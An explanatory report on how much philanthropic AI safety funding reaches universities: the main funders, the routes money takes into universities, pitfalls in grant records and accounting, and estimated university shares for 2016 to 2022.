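# How much philanthropic AI safety money reaches universities, and which universities receive it

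## Who gives money for AI safety, and how does it reach universities?

AI safety philanthropy is money that private donors give to reduce serious risks from advanced artificial intelligence. It pays for technical research on making AI systems reliable and controllable, for policy work, and for training people to do either. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put the turning point in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the MIT professor Max Tegmark co-founded. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began building its AI programme the following year and quickly became the main funder. Some of the money goes to universities, and much of the rest goes to independent research groups, policy organisations and training programmes.

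Campos and Schiff distinguish AI safety philanthropy from the movement for AI ethics, which concentrates on bias, transparency and unequal power. Safety donors worry more about catastrophes, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or systems that escape human control. Campos and Schiff acknowledge that the two overlap, since both care about privacy, manipulation and independent audits. Still, a foundation's grant to a law school to study biased hiring software falls outside AI safety philanthropy, even if a safety donor funds another researcher there.

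Governments and companies also pay for AI safety research at universities. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of donors published by the grant platform Manifund, keeps several of these schemes separate from its main list. AI Forge, a joint programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), offers university-led teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work. The company Mercor has set aside $5 million for awards that go to the researcher's institution, which may be a university. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised computing power it values at $250 million over five years.

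Some funds mix government, philanthropic and company money. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund for alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The fund's backers include government agencies, the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences and the company OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. A professor with an award from the fund holds partly philanthropic money, but people outside the fund can't tell how much of it is philanthropic.

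### The main funders

The figures below come from the 1 November 2026 version of Manifund's digest. Many are best guesses from public information, and some money appears in two rows because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
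| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the money in the 2025 column, so any estimate of the universities' share depends mostly on its grants. It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, and its older grant pages still use that name. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that the change accompanied a plan to raise money from many donors and to turn its programme areas into funds that others can join. Its founding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who still supply most of Coefficient Giving's money. Many of the same grants therefore also appear on Good Ventures'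 website.

Even for this funder, the total for a single year depends on which grants are counted. Manifund's figure of $409 million combines two public grant lists, with $324.3 million from the fund for AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024, and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient funds many academics but has no policy of preferring them. It usually finds grantees through its own research and occasionally issues open calls. Professors could apply to one such call, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which set out 21 research areas.

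Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, and it directs most of its money by recommending grants to them. The $200 million for 2026 was a target in hiring material that Longview has since taken down. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, funds work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. Its $100 million is a ceiling for everything it supports, including animal welfare, so the AI part must be smaller.

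The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of part-time evaluators. Moskovitz joined as a second donor in 2026 and is paying for $29 million of that year's $63 million main round, so his money now reaches the field through more than one channel. SFF mostly funds independent organisations, but it also funds some university labs. A list in Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration*, a page in an online grant database, includes $170,000 in 2025 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University. "Responsible AI" is a term more associated with the ethics movement, so whether this grant counts as AI safety funding depends on whether one goes by the donor's purpose or the lab's subject.

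Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is the only funder in the table that normally supports academics. In 2025 it gave $10 million to 27 research projects, or roughly $370,000 each. That total was about a fortieth of what Coefficient gave.

The OpenAI Foundation is hard to classify as a philanthropic or corporate funder. Its grants are legally philanthropy because it is a non-profit, but its wealth depends heavily on its large stake in the company OpenAI. OpenAI's own payment to the Alignment Project is clearly company money. By 1 November 2026 the Foundation had not published a list of the grants in its AI resilience programme, so the $250 million is an estimate that cannot be broken down by recipient.

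The small-grants funds mostly support individuals and new projects. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, pays people to move into AI safety work. Manifund lets anyone post a proposal publicly. The Transformative AI Fund (the Long-Term Future Fund until August 2026) typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps, is larger but has no open application. A doctoral student might well live on a grant from one of these funds without the university handling the money.

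### Six routes into a university

A funder that wants to create a new field of research can pay for a centre. In August 2016 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $5,555,550 over five years to the University of California, Berkeley, so that the computer scientist Stuart Russell could launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The funder expected a well-funded centre at a major university to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and to help establish the subject as a normal part of machine learning (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, 2016). Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money.

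Coefficient's grant came to about $1.1 million a year. That was most of the $1.5 million to $2 million Russell thought the centre could spend in its first year, but a small part of the roughly $7 million he thought it could eventually spend. Coefficient renewed its support in January 2021 with a larger grant of $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021).

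Project grants are narrower, supporting one professor or a small team for a stated purpose. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) records $2,587,634 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's lab to buy computing power. Schmidt Sciences gave $500,000 to Huan Sun, Yu Su and Zhiqiang Lin at Ohio State University for AI safety research, according to *Event Recap* (2026) from the university's data analytics institute, TDAI. The professor writes the proposal, but the university normally signs the agreement, receives the money and is responsible for how the lab spends it. A project grant whose legal recipient is a university is a direct grant.

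A donor can also make a gift, which gives the researchers more freedom. In October 2017 Coefficient made two gifts to Berkeley, totaling $1,450,016, for a four-year project led by Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017), each professor planned to spend about a fifth of their time on the project, with help from four graduate students. They planned to start with robots that misbehave because their objective is badly specified, but they could change focus later. Dragan's group, the InterACT Lab, received a separate gift of $775,000, as Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* records.

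Fellowships fund students rather than projects. Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $400,000 for a summer programme at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative that matched students with mentors. The money went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) rather than to Stanford. Despite its name, BERI is an independent charity and not part of the University of California.

BERI is the clearest example of an intermediary, an organization outside the university that receives grants and passes money or services on to university researchers. It buys them things that are hard to get through a university's purchasing system, such as equipment, software and food. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — InterACT Lab* records $59,400 for the same Dragan lab that received the $775,000 gift. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* records another $500,000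 over two years for stipends, software and computing for interns at CHAI. Open Philanthropy also gave BERI $70,000 to take on more university groups in 2024.

Finally, a philanthropist can give money to a government agency and let it choose the researchers. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended giving the NSF $5 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme on the safety of machine learning systems. The NSF later announced $10.9 million of awards under the programme. The donor benefits from the agency's reviewers and its standing among academics, but gives up control over who gets the money.

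### Gifts, grants and indirect costs

In everyday speech, a grant is any money from a foundation, but universities use the word more strictly. Stanford University's policy *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* (1979, last revised in 2022) treats a grant as one type of "sponsored project", in which the university agrees to a statement of work, usually with a line-item budget, and often has to return unspent money. The university may also owe the sponsor "deliverables", such as technical reports or rights to inventions. A donor who makes a gift can name its purpose and ask for progress reports but expects nothing of significant value in return.

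According to the University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022), private foundations almost always call the money they give a "grant", even when the university records it as a gift. A search of only a campus's sponsored research awards would therefore miss some philanthropic support.

The distinction also affects how much money reaches the lab. Universities add indirect costs, or overhead, to a grant to cover buildings and administration, which they cannot easily charge to any one project. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' overhead to 10 percent of direct costs, so overhead can take at most one eleventh of the total grant. A request for $110 may include $10 of overhead, because the other $100 is direct costs. A request for $100 may not, because $10 is about 11 percent of the remaining $90.

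US government grants usually carry far more overhead. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, spent about $26 billion on direct costs and $9 billion on overhead in fiscal year 2023, or about 35 cents of overhead for each dollar of direct cost (NIH, 2025). At that ratio, $1 million of direct research spending requires a federal grant of about $1.35 million, while a Coefficient grant need not exceed $1.1 million. The real difference is somewhat smaller. According to UC Davis' *Understanding Indirect (Facilities and Administration) Costs and Addressing Common Myths*, foundations often accept as direct costs some expenses that federal rules class as indirect. Universities must also still pay for building costs such as heating, whatever the funder's cap. Stanford charges its full rate on sponsored projects unless it grants a waiver, so a funder with a low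 cap is asking the university to forgo some overhead.

Gifts avoid indirect costs but not fees. UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006), as revised in 2021, sets a standard fee of 10.5 percent on research gifts, meaning money given without contractual conditions for the research of named faculty members or programmes. The fee on a gift of $775,000 would be $81,375, whereas a grant of the same size under Coefficient's cap could carry no more than about $70,500 in overhead. A gift to Berkeley therefore saves no money, and its attraction is the freedom it gives the researcher. Student aid is cheaper still at Stanford, which charges no indirect costs on fellowships.

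### The name on the record

A grant database normally lists one recipient, the body that received the money from the funder. For a centre, a project grant or a gift, this is the university. Even then, the entry can leave out other universities whose staff are involved. CHAI's founding team included professors at Cornell and the University of Michigan, but Berkeley was the grant's only recipient.

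When money takes the other routes, grant records don't show the university at all. Dragan's lab received two payments for the same work, but a search for grants to Berkeley shows only the $775,000, not the $59,400. The $5 million for machine learning safety is listed as a grant to a government agency, the NSF. The universities that won awards from the programme appear only in the NSF's own records, where the awards look like ordinary federal funding.

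In a call for new collaborators, BERI said it had provided over $6 million in support to university groups since 2017, including groups at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford and MIT. That is only about a third of what CHAI alone received in its two large grants. Grants made through BERI can also be hard to match to a university. In June 2022, Coefficient recommended $40,000 for Samuel Bowman, a professor at New York University, to build a dataset for research on aligning language models. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research* lists BERI as the recipient. Someone searching for New York University would therefore miss the grant, and someone searching carelessly for "Berkeley" would credit it to the wrong university.

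## How can the university share be measured, and what do the public records miss?

The best-known tallies of AI safety funding sort the money by funder, research topic or cause. None of them gives a yearly figure for universities, so anyone who wants one has to build it from lists of individual grants. The last step is a simple division:

> University share = money to universities in a year ÷ all AI safety philanthropy in the same year

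Both amounts depend on choices about which grants to include and which year to put them in.

### From a list of grants to a share

DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, a copy of the list that Coefficient published under its old name, has five fields: the grant's title, recipient organisation, focus area, amount and date. No field marks the recipient as a university, a charity or a company, so someone has to classify the recipients by name. Good Ventures has a similar downloadable file, but adding the two together would count many grants twice.

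Grants have to be classified by purpose as well as by recipient, because large universities get grants for many kinds of work. For example, Open Philanthropy lists Berkeley as the recipient of both $2,587,634 for AI safety computing and $550,000 for devices that chlorinate water.

Three counts are useful for measuring the university share. The narrow count includes only direct grants to universities for technical AI safety research. The broad count includes every direct grant to a university for AI safety purposes, including policy centres, economics and forecasting. The extended count adds money that reaches university researchers through intermediaries such as BERI. The $775,000 gift to Anca Dragan's lab at Berkeley belongs in all three counts, while the $59,400 that the lab received through BERI belongs only in the extended count.

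Each count is divided by the same total, so a share based on the narrow count is the fraction of all the field's money that pays for technical research at universities. Finding the fraction of technical research money that goes to universities would require dividing by technical grants alone, which would give a higher figure.

Adjusting for inflation doesn't change the university share within a single year, because it changes the university money and the total by the same proportion. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants, lists amounts in 2020 dollars, which helps when comparing the size of grants made years apart.

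### Award year or spending year

Grants to universities often last several years. An analyst can count the whole sum in the year of the award (award-year accounting) or spread it over the years in which the university spends it.

The two large grants to CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, show how much this matters. The $11,955,246 grant from January 2021 comes to $2,391,049 a year when spread evenly over five years. The earlier grant of $5,555,550, also over five years, comes to $1,111,110 a year. It began in August 2016, so five months of it fall in 2016 and seven months in 2021.

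| Year | Booked in the award year | Spread over the term |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $5.56M | $0.46M |
| Each year, 2017 to 2020 | $0 | $1.11M |
| 2021 | $11.96M | $3.04M |
| Each year, 2022 to 2025 | $0 | $2.39M |

Both columns total $17.51 million, but the award-year column makes CHAI appear to have no money in 2018, when it was probably about halfway through spending its first grant.

Spreading a grant evenly over several years is also a guess, since new centres take time to hire. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), published by the Centre for Effective Altruism, assumes that researchers spent none of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants that year, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. It assumes this delay because money usually takes several months to get through a university's bureaucracy.

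University funding and the field's total spending must be counted the same way. The Centre for Effective Altruism's article estimates that the field spent $6.56 million in 2016. Dividing the full CHAI award by that total gives 85 percent, which is meaningless because the award covers five years and the total covers one. With the award spread over its term, CHAI's share of 2016 spending is 7 percent.

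The yearly figures in later sections use award-year accounting for both parts of the share, counting each grant in full in the year it was awarded. This is because grant lists date every award but have no field for its length, which readers have to look for in the description. With this method, one big grant can dominate a year, so an average over several years is more informative than a single year's figure.

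Sorting grants by award date can also put money in the wrong year, because funders sometimes revise a grant's amount later. Open Philanthropy updated the amount of its 2021 grant to CHAI in April 2024. If it increased the amount, the money added in 2024 now appears under 2021.

### With and without Georgetown

In 2019 Coefficient gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which does policy research. The grant belongs in the broad count but not the narrow one.

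One compilation of the field's history records about $128 million in individual grants from 2014 to 2019. Georgetown's $55 million and CHAI's first $5.56 million together make up 47 percent of that, while CHAI's grant alone makes up 4.3 percent. The decision whether to count Georgetown's funding as AI safety research therefore changes the result by a factor of eleven. Other universities also received grants in those years, so the full university share was higher with or without Georgetown.

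Without Georgetown's grant, the total would be about $73 million and CHAI's share would be 7.6 percent. This is a reasonable way to measure how donors divided the rest of their money, but it no longer gives a share of all AI safety philanthropy.

Georgetown raises another difficulty because a university can pass money on to other organisations. FAR.AI, an independent AI safety research organisation, named CSET as one of its main supporters when it announced more than $30 million in commitments (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)). If a philanthropist gives money to CSET and CSET passes some of it to FAR.AI, an analyst could count the same dollars twice, once as a grant to a university and once as a grant to an independent organisation. The broad count credits the money to Georgetown, the legal recipient, even if the research happens elsewhere.

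### What earlier analysts counted

The Centre for Effective Altruism's article starts from organisations' budgets instead of lists of grants. It includes only organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and it estimates the relevant proportion for those with other interests. It also includes company researchers, at roughly $300,000 each. Its totals are $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017.

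The article divides this spending by field of work, not by type of institution. For 2014, the university share was roughly half of a very small field, because almost all the work was split roughly evenly between Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the independent Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, so the share can't be estimated the same way.

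A later tally of the whole field, first posted in 2023 and updated in January 2025, relies mainly on funders' grant databases. It puts the 2024 total at $111.2 million, but about $20 million of that came from the NSF and OpenAI and so isn't philanthropic. The tally covers universities separately, citing a rough estimate that academics contribute about as much to AI safety as the effective altruism movement, whose donors supplied much of the field's early funding. That estimate can't be used to measure philanthropic giving to universities, because it includes a discounted portion of ordinary computer science, much of which governments pay for.

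Other analysts have looked at a single funder. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorts Coefficient's grants by research topic, in most cases from the grant's name alone. The analyst spent a few hours on the sorting and acknowledges that it contains errors. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* comes closer to the method needed to measure a university share, because its author looked at the websites of all 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for money that year. The author could have recorded which recipients were universities at the same time.

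The SFF analysis also helps estimate the total. It classifies 86 percent of the fund's 2025 money as AI funding, which is about $29.5 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended. Manifund's table of AI safety funders lists $35 million for SFF, and using that number would slightly understate the universities' share.

The compilation behind the $128 million figure contains 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026. It links funders to research topics but records recipients only in free-text descriptions. It also mixes philanthropy with government programmes, some counted at their full announced budget, so its later totals are much less useful here than its early ones.

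Manifund's Trace, a database launched in August 2026, is probably the best starting point for a fuller calculation. At launch it covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, more than 4,500 grants and more than 1,800 recipients, according to *Announcing Trace*. By 1 November it covered $3.5 billion. Users can search by organisation, funder or cause area. The launch post describes no breakdown by type of recipient, but anyone can download the grants and mark which recipients are universities.

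Anyone who did this would still have to check the entries. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some may be wrong. Trace also takes records from an older database, Vipul Naik's Donations List Website, and Naik asked Manifund to tell users that his data is preliminary and not fully vetted.

### Four totals for 2024

Published totals for Coefficient's giving in 2024 differ by a factor of six. The table gives four figures and the share of each that a hypothetical $10 million in university grants would represent.

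The second figure comes from Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, a review by the head of the organisation.

| Source | Total for 2024 | What it covers | Share if universities got $10M |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* | $28M | Technical grants in one focus area, as listed by October | 36% |
| Berger | about $50M | Technical safety research projects | 20% |
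| Field-wide tally, January 2025 | $63.6M | AI safety grants in the public database | 16% |
| Coefficient Giving | $168M | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | 6% |

The $28 million figure is low partly because the analyst compiled it in October. Scaled up to a full year, it would be about $34 million, well short of Berger's $50 million. Late publication of grants probably explains much of the remaining gap. In a reply to the analysis, someone from the funder pointed out that it had not yet put some of its approved 2024 grants on its website.

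This affected the analyst's conclusions as well as the total. Excluding grants for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do, the analyst found that technical funding was on course to fall from $62.1 million in 2022 to $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83 percent. Berger reports that about $25 million of the $50 million went to benchmarks for AI agents, which leaves about $25 million for everything else, a drop of about 60 percent from 2022. The analyst and Berger may classify benchmark grants differently. Even so, the incomplete list seems to have made a real decline look considerably steeper than it was.

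Coefficient's $168 million figure is larger than the October analyst's $50 million mainly because it covers more, including security and fieldbuilding, such as training programmes and mentoring. The analyst counted grants in the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but Coefficient files much of its fieldbuilding under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Coefficient's figure also counts commitments, whether or not they have appeared in a public list. Coefficient gives no breakdown of the $168 million, so outsiders can't tell how much each difference contributes.

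SFF has the same problem as Coefficient. The January 2025 tally put SFF's total grants for 2024 at $19.86 million, including $13.2 million for AI safety. According to Manifund, SFF's own chart now shows $41 million for that year.

For most purposes, the best way to calculate the university share is to divide the university grants on a list by the total of all grants on the same list. A university grant missing from the list is then missing from both figures, while a missing grant to an independent organisation affects only the total. Dividing listed university grants by a total that the funder announced separately makes the share too low, because that total includes unlisted grants that nobody can check for university recipients.

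### Missing, late and misplaced grants

Coefficient Giving promises in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* to list the vast majority of each fund's grants, usually within a few months. It withholds a few when publishing them could endanger the recipient or undermine the work. It doesn't state what the withheld grants are worth, but figures from the Long-Term Future Fund give some idea of the scale for a smaller funder. In a report on a period ending in April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues wrote that 52 grantees had asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. These grants were worth $1.41 million, equal to about 12 percent of the $12.16 million the fund paid out.

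The fund's public database has a larger gap. Manifund compared it with the fund's own payout chart and found that about 123 grants, worth $4.9 million, were missing. Since the fund mostly supports individuals, few of the missing grants probably went directly to universities.

Coefficient's grants database also generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, who supplied about 15 percent of what Coefficient raised or directed across all its causes in 2024. Berger said this gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of the organisation's work. Coefficient has since moved to separate databases for its funds, so lists from before and after the change may not cover quite the same money.

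Some grants are published late because of backlogs, or because the grantee wants to put out a press release or build a website first, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*. The Future of Life Institute did not publish its 2025 grants, worth $7.08 million, until July 2026. A university share calculated in January will therefore often be out of date by summer.

Funders also revise grant records after publishing them. In the second half of September 2026, the 2025 total for Coefficient's fund for global catastrophic risks fell from $97 million to $85 million. Manifund suspects that Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants. Anyone who publishes a university share should give the date they downloaded the data.

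University grants can also be filed under unexpected categories. Open Philanthropy gave Rutgers University $26,675 for a paper on how quickly AI capabilities might advance and filed the grant under capacity building for global catastrophic risks. An analyst who looked only at the AI focus area would miss it. Larger grants can have confusing labels too. Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research* labels an $885,000 gift from December 2024 "Global Catastrophic Risks", although the description places it within the funder's focus area for AI risk. That gift also came too late for the October analysis.

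Sometimes one entry covers many grants, as when Open Philanthropy grouped the grants for its university organiser fellowship on a single page. Such an entry may be clearly connected to universities but omit which campuses were involved and whether any of them handled the money.

Overlap between funders inflates the total. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact a three-year grant of $25.6 million, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. Adding Coefficient's grant to BlueDot's own grants counts some of the money twice. The best solution is to count money when the original donor gives it and leave out grants that a fund makes with another funder's money. The extended count can still include any of that money that reaches a university. But funds often mix money from several donors, which makes the exact overlap impossible to trace.

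Funders that report only a total create the opposite imbalance. Manifund estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million since it began, but Trace itemises only 9 percent of this. The other 91 percent counts towards the total but not towards the university money, even if some of it went to universities. Leaving out the unitemised money avoids this bias but ignores most of a substantial funder's giving.

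### Why 2026 is the hardest year to measure

All these problems are worst for recent grants, and the much larger grants in 2026 complicate matters further. On 1 November, Coefficient Giving's two relevant lists showed a total of $286.9 million for 2026 ($240.6 million and $46.3 million). That was less than the $352 million it had reported committing to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in August alone.

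The biggest omission is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient described the grant as its largest ever for AI safety. Manifund found that the database also lacked a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, an independent lab, and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute. The three grants total at least $240 million, more than four fifths of the amount on the lists.

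If the lists contained $10 million in grants to universities, that would be 3.5 percent of the listed money. The share would fall to 2.2 percent if only the Resolution grant were added to the total, and to 1 percent if the total were the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. The last figure is surely too low, since some of the unlisted money will go to universities. The money for Tsimerman's institute could count as either university or non-university funding, because Coefficient did not name a host university when it announced the grant.

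Grants to universities may also take longer to reach the lists. Open Philanthropy used to warn applicants that formal approval could take a few weeks for an ordinary US charity but a few months for a university. Coefficient has sped up its decisions, and it approved the Tsimerman grant 12 days after the first conversation. It is unclear whether the paperwork for universities has become equally fast. If it hasn't, an early count for 2026 will miss a disproportionate number of university grants, which would partly offset the effect of the missing money for Resolution and Redwood.

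Schmidt Sciences mostly funds academics, so almost all of the money missing from its public records is for universities. It selected 21 projects on the computing that AI models do while answering a question, but has not published the award dates or the total. Announcements from the University of Texas at Austin and Stanford suggest that the awards date from early 2026. At the 2025 average of about $370,000 per project, the 21 projects would total nearly $8 million, though they may be larger or smaller. Schmidt Sciences also ran three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 and had not announced any winners by 1 November.

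## How much went to universities each year from 2016 to 2022?

Universities received at least $159 million in AI safety philanthropy from 2016 to 2022, about 45 percent of the roughly $355 million that the main donors gave. Georgetown's policy centre, CSET, received $102 million of the university money. On the narrow count, which covers only technical research, universities received about $41 million, or 12 percent of the $355 million.

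The amounts vary widely from year to year. All the university grants in the table came from Coefficient Giving, which filed them under its AI focus area. A plus sign means the figure is a minimum.

| Year | All AI safety philanthropy | Universities, narrow count | Universities, broad count | Broad share | Awards behind the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about $12M | $5.6M+ | $5.6M+ | roughly half | Berkeley's CHAI, $5.6M |
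| 2017 | $33.4M+ | $1.5M+ | $3.4M+ | roughly 10–25% | OpenAI, $30M (not a university) |
| 2018 | $1.7M+ | $0+ | $0.4M+ | unknown | AI politics research at Oxford, $0.4M |
| 2019 | $58.6M+ | $1.3M+ | $56.3M+ | 40–96% | Georgetown's CSET, $55M |
| 2020 | $2.9M+ | $0+ | $0.6M+ | unknown | MIT research on AI trends, $0.6M |
| 2021 | $62.8M+ | $14.9M+ | $61.8M+ | 42–98% | CSET, $46.9M; CHAI, $12.0M |
| 2022 | $106M+ | about $17.8M | about $31.4M | about 30% | Open call for alignment projects, $16.6M; MIT, $13.3M |

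### How firm the figures are

The totals for 2017 to 2021 include only awards of known size, most of which went to universities. Dividing by these totals would make the universities' share look far too high, so the lower ends of the ranges for 2019 and 2021 use an upper limit on each year's total instead.

The field-wide tally of January 2025 put Coefficient's AI safety grants at about $336 million, including $46 million in 2023, which leaves about $290 million through 2022. Subtracting the known awards for all other years leaves at most $109 million for 2019 and $113 million for 2021. The same tally implies that the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund gave at most $33 million to AI safety by the end of 2022. Even if the two funds had given all $33 million in 2019, and none of it to universities, the universities' share that year would have been 40 percent.

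On the same assumptions, universities received at least 58 percent of AI safety philanthropy across 2019 and 2021 combined. The combined figure is better than one for either year alone because the unidentified money can't all belong to both years.

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, from the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimates that the field spent $6.56 million in 2016, which is the best stand-in for total philanthropic funding that year. Only about $0.46 million of that would have come from Berkeley's new grant. Counting the full grant instead raises the total to about $12 million, nearly half of it Berkeley's. This total mixes spending with awards and includes company researchers, so universities may have received a larger share of that year's philanthropy.

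The 2022 total is the most reliable. An early copy of Coefficient's list for that year contains 47 AI grants worth $72.3 million, and a later increase to one of them raised the sum to $74.4 million. The other $32 million came from the FTX Future Fund.

The table omits some known university grants. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants, made up to 2020, that went at least partly towards AI governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Twelve supported work at universities, including George Mason University in 2016, Yale and UCLA in 2017, and Stanford in 2020. The table leaves out these four because the list gives no amounts. It also leaves out a 2017 grant for the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang. The missing grants matter most in years with little recorded funding, when one ordinary project grant could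 double the broad count.

### Berkeley's two five-year grants

When Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was considering its 2016 grant to launch CHAI, Stuart Russell had also applied to the NSF for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Coefficient thought the competition was stiff and decided not to wait for the result, which was at least several months away. It also expected long-term funding to help Russell recruit. It gave a 50 percent chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation among Coefficient's technical advisers. Coefficient's grant covered little more than half of that spending, so the rest depended on other donors.

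CHAI's next large award came near the end of the first five years. Before then, Open Philanthropy records a $200,000 supplement in 2019 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Another $705,000 went to BERI for its work with CHAI, including a year of funding for machine learning researchers BERI had hired (Open Philanthropy). The BERI money belongs only in the extended count.

Open Philanthropy's January 2021 renewal of its grant to CHAI was more than twice the size of the first grant. Open Philanthropy said the renewal was meant to expand CHAI's research and student training. The renewal made up about 80 percent of the narrow count for 2021, although the money was to last five years.

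### The $30 million for OpenAI

In March 2017, Coefficient recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a small non-profit working mainly on making AI more capable. Hoffman (2017), a blogger who criticised the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted it as larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined.

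Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI the money partly to gain influence. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member oversaw its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the research the money would pay for. It thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. It was also comfortable giving so much because OpenAI had other large sources of money, which was less true of Open Philanthropy's other grantees in the field.

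The known university grants in 2017 came to $3.4 million, about a ninth of OpenAI's award. Even if the missing grants had brought the universities' total to $10 million, their share couldn't have exceeded 25 percent. The low share is therefore weak evidence about whether Coefficient had lost interest in academics. Coefficient gave Oxford about $2 million in the same month as OpenAI's award and two Berkeley professors $1.5 million in October.

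The total includes the OpenAI grant because the donor gave it to reduce AI risk, though it could arguably be excluded, since much of the work it supported was ordinary AI research. Excluding it would raise the universities' share for the whole period from 45 to 49 percent, a modest change compared with the effect on 2017.

### Whether Oxford appears at all

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), now closed, was one of the first academic groups to study risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI totaling $20.4 million, but files only one of them, for about $2 million, under AI.

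| Grant to FHI | Amount | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| General support | $1,995,425 | Potential Risks from Advanced AI |
| Work on global catastrophic risks | $12,250,810 | Global Catastrophic Risks |
| Research scholars programmes (2021) | $3,121,861 | Global Catastrophic Risks |
| Economist survey | $30,000 | Global Catastrophic Risks |
| Research scholars programme | $1,586,224 | Capacity Building |
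| New doctoral positions | $939,263 | Capacity Building |
| Administrative and operational support | $400,000 | Capacity Building |
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | $115,652 | Biosecurity |

The one grant labelled AI, general support awarded to FHI in March 2017, was partly for other work. FHI planned to use it mainly to build up its reserves and hire staff. Open Philanthropy explains that Coefficient treated it as also covering an earlier grant to hire Piers Millett for biosecurity research.

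Some of the $12.25 million renewal in 2018 clearly paid for AI safety work, but no public breakdown shows how much. Open Philanthropy says the money was for work on AI risk, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", the study of what matters most for humanity's long-term future. Its staff guessed that less than 35 percent of the renewal supported AI governance, which would be less than $4.3 million. That guess excludes any technical work on AI safety. The $12.25 million was the part committed so far of a package worth up to £13.4 million over three years, with the rest dependent on successful hiring.

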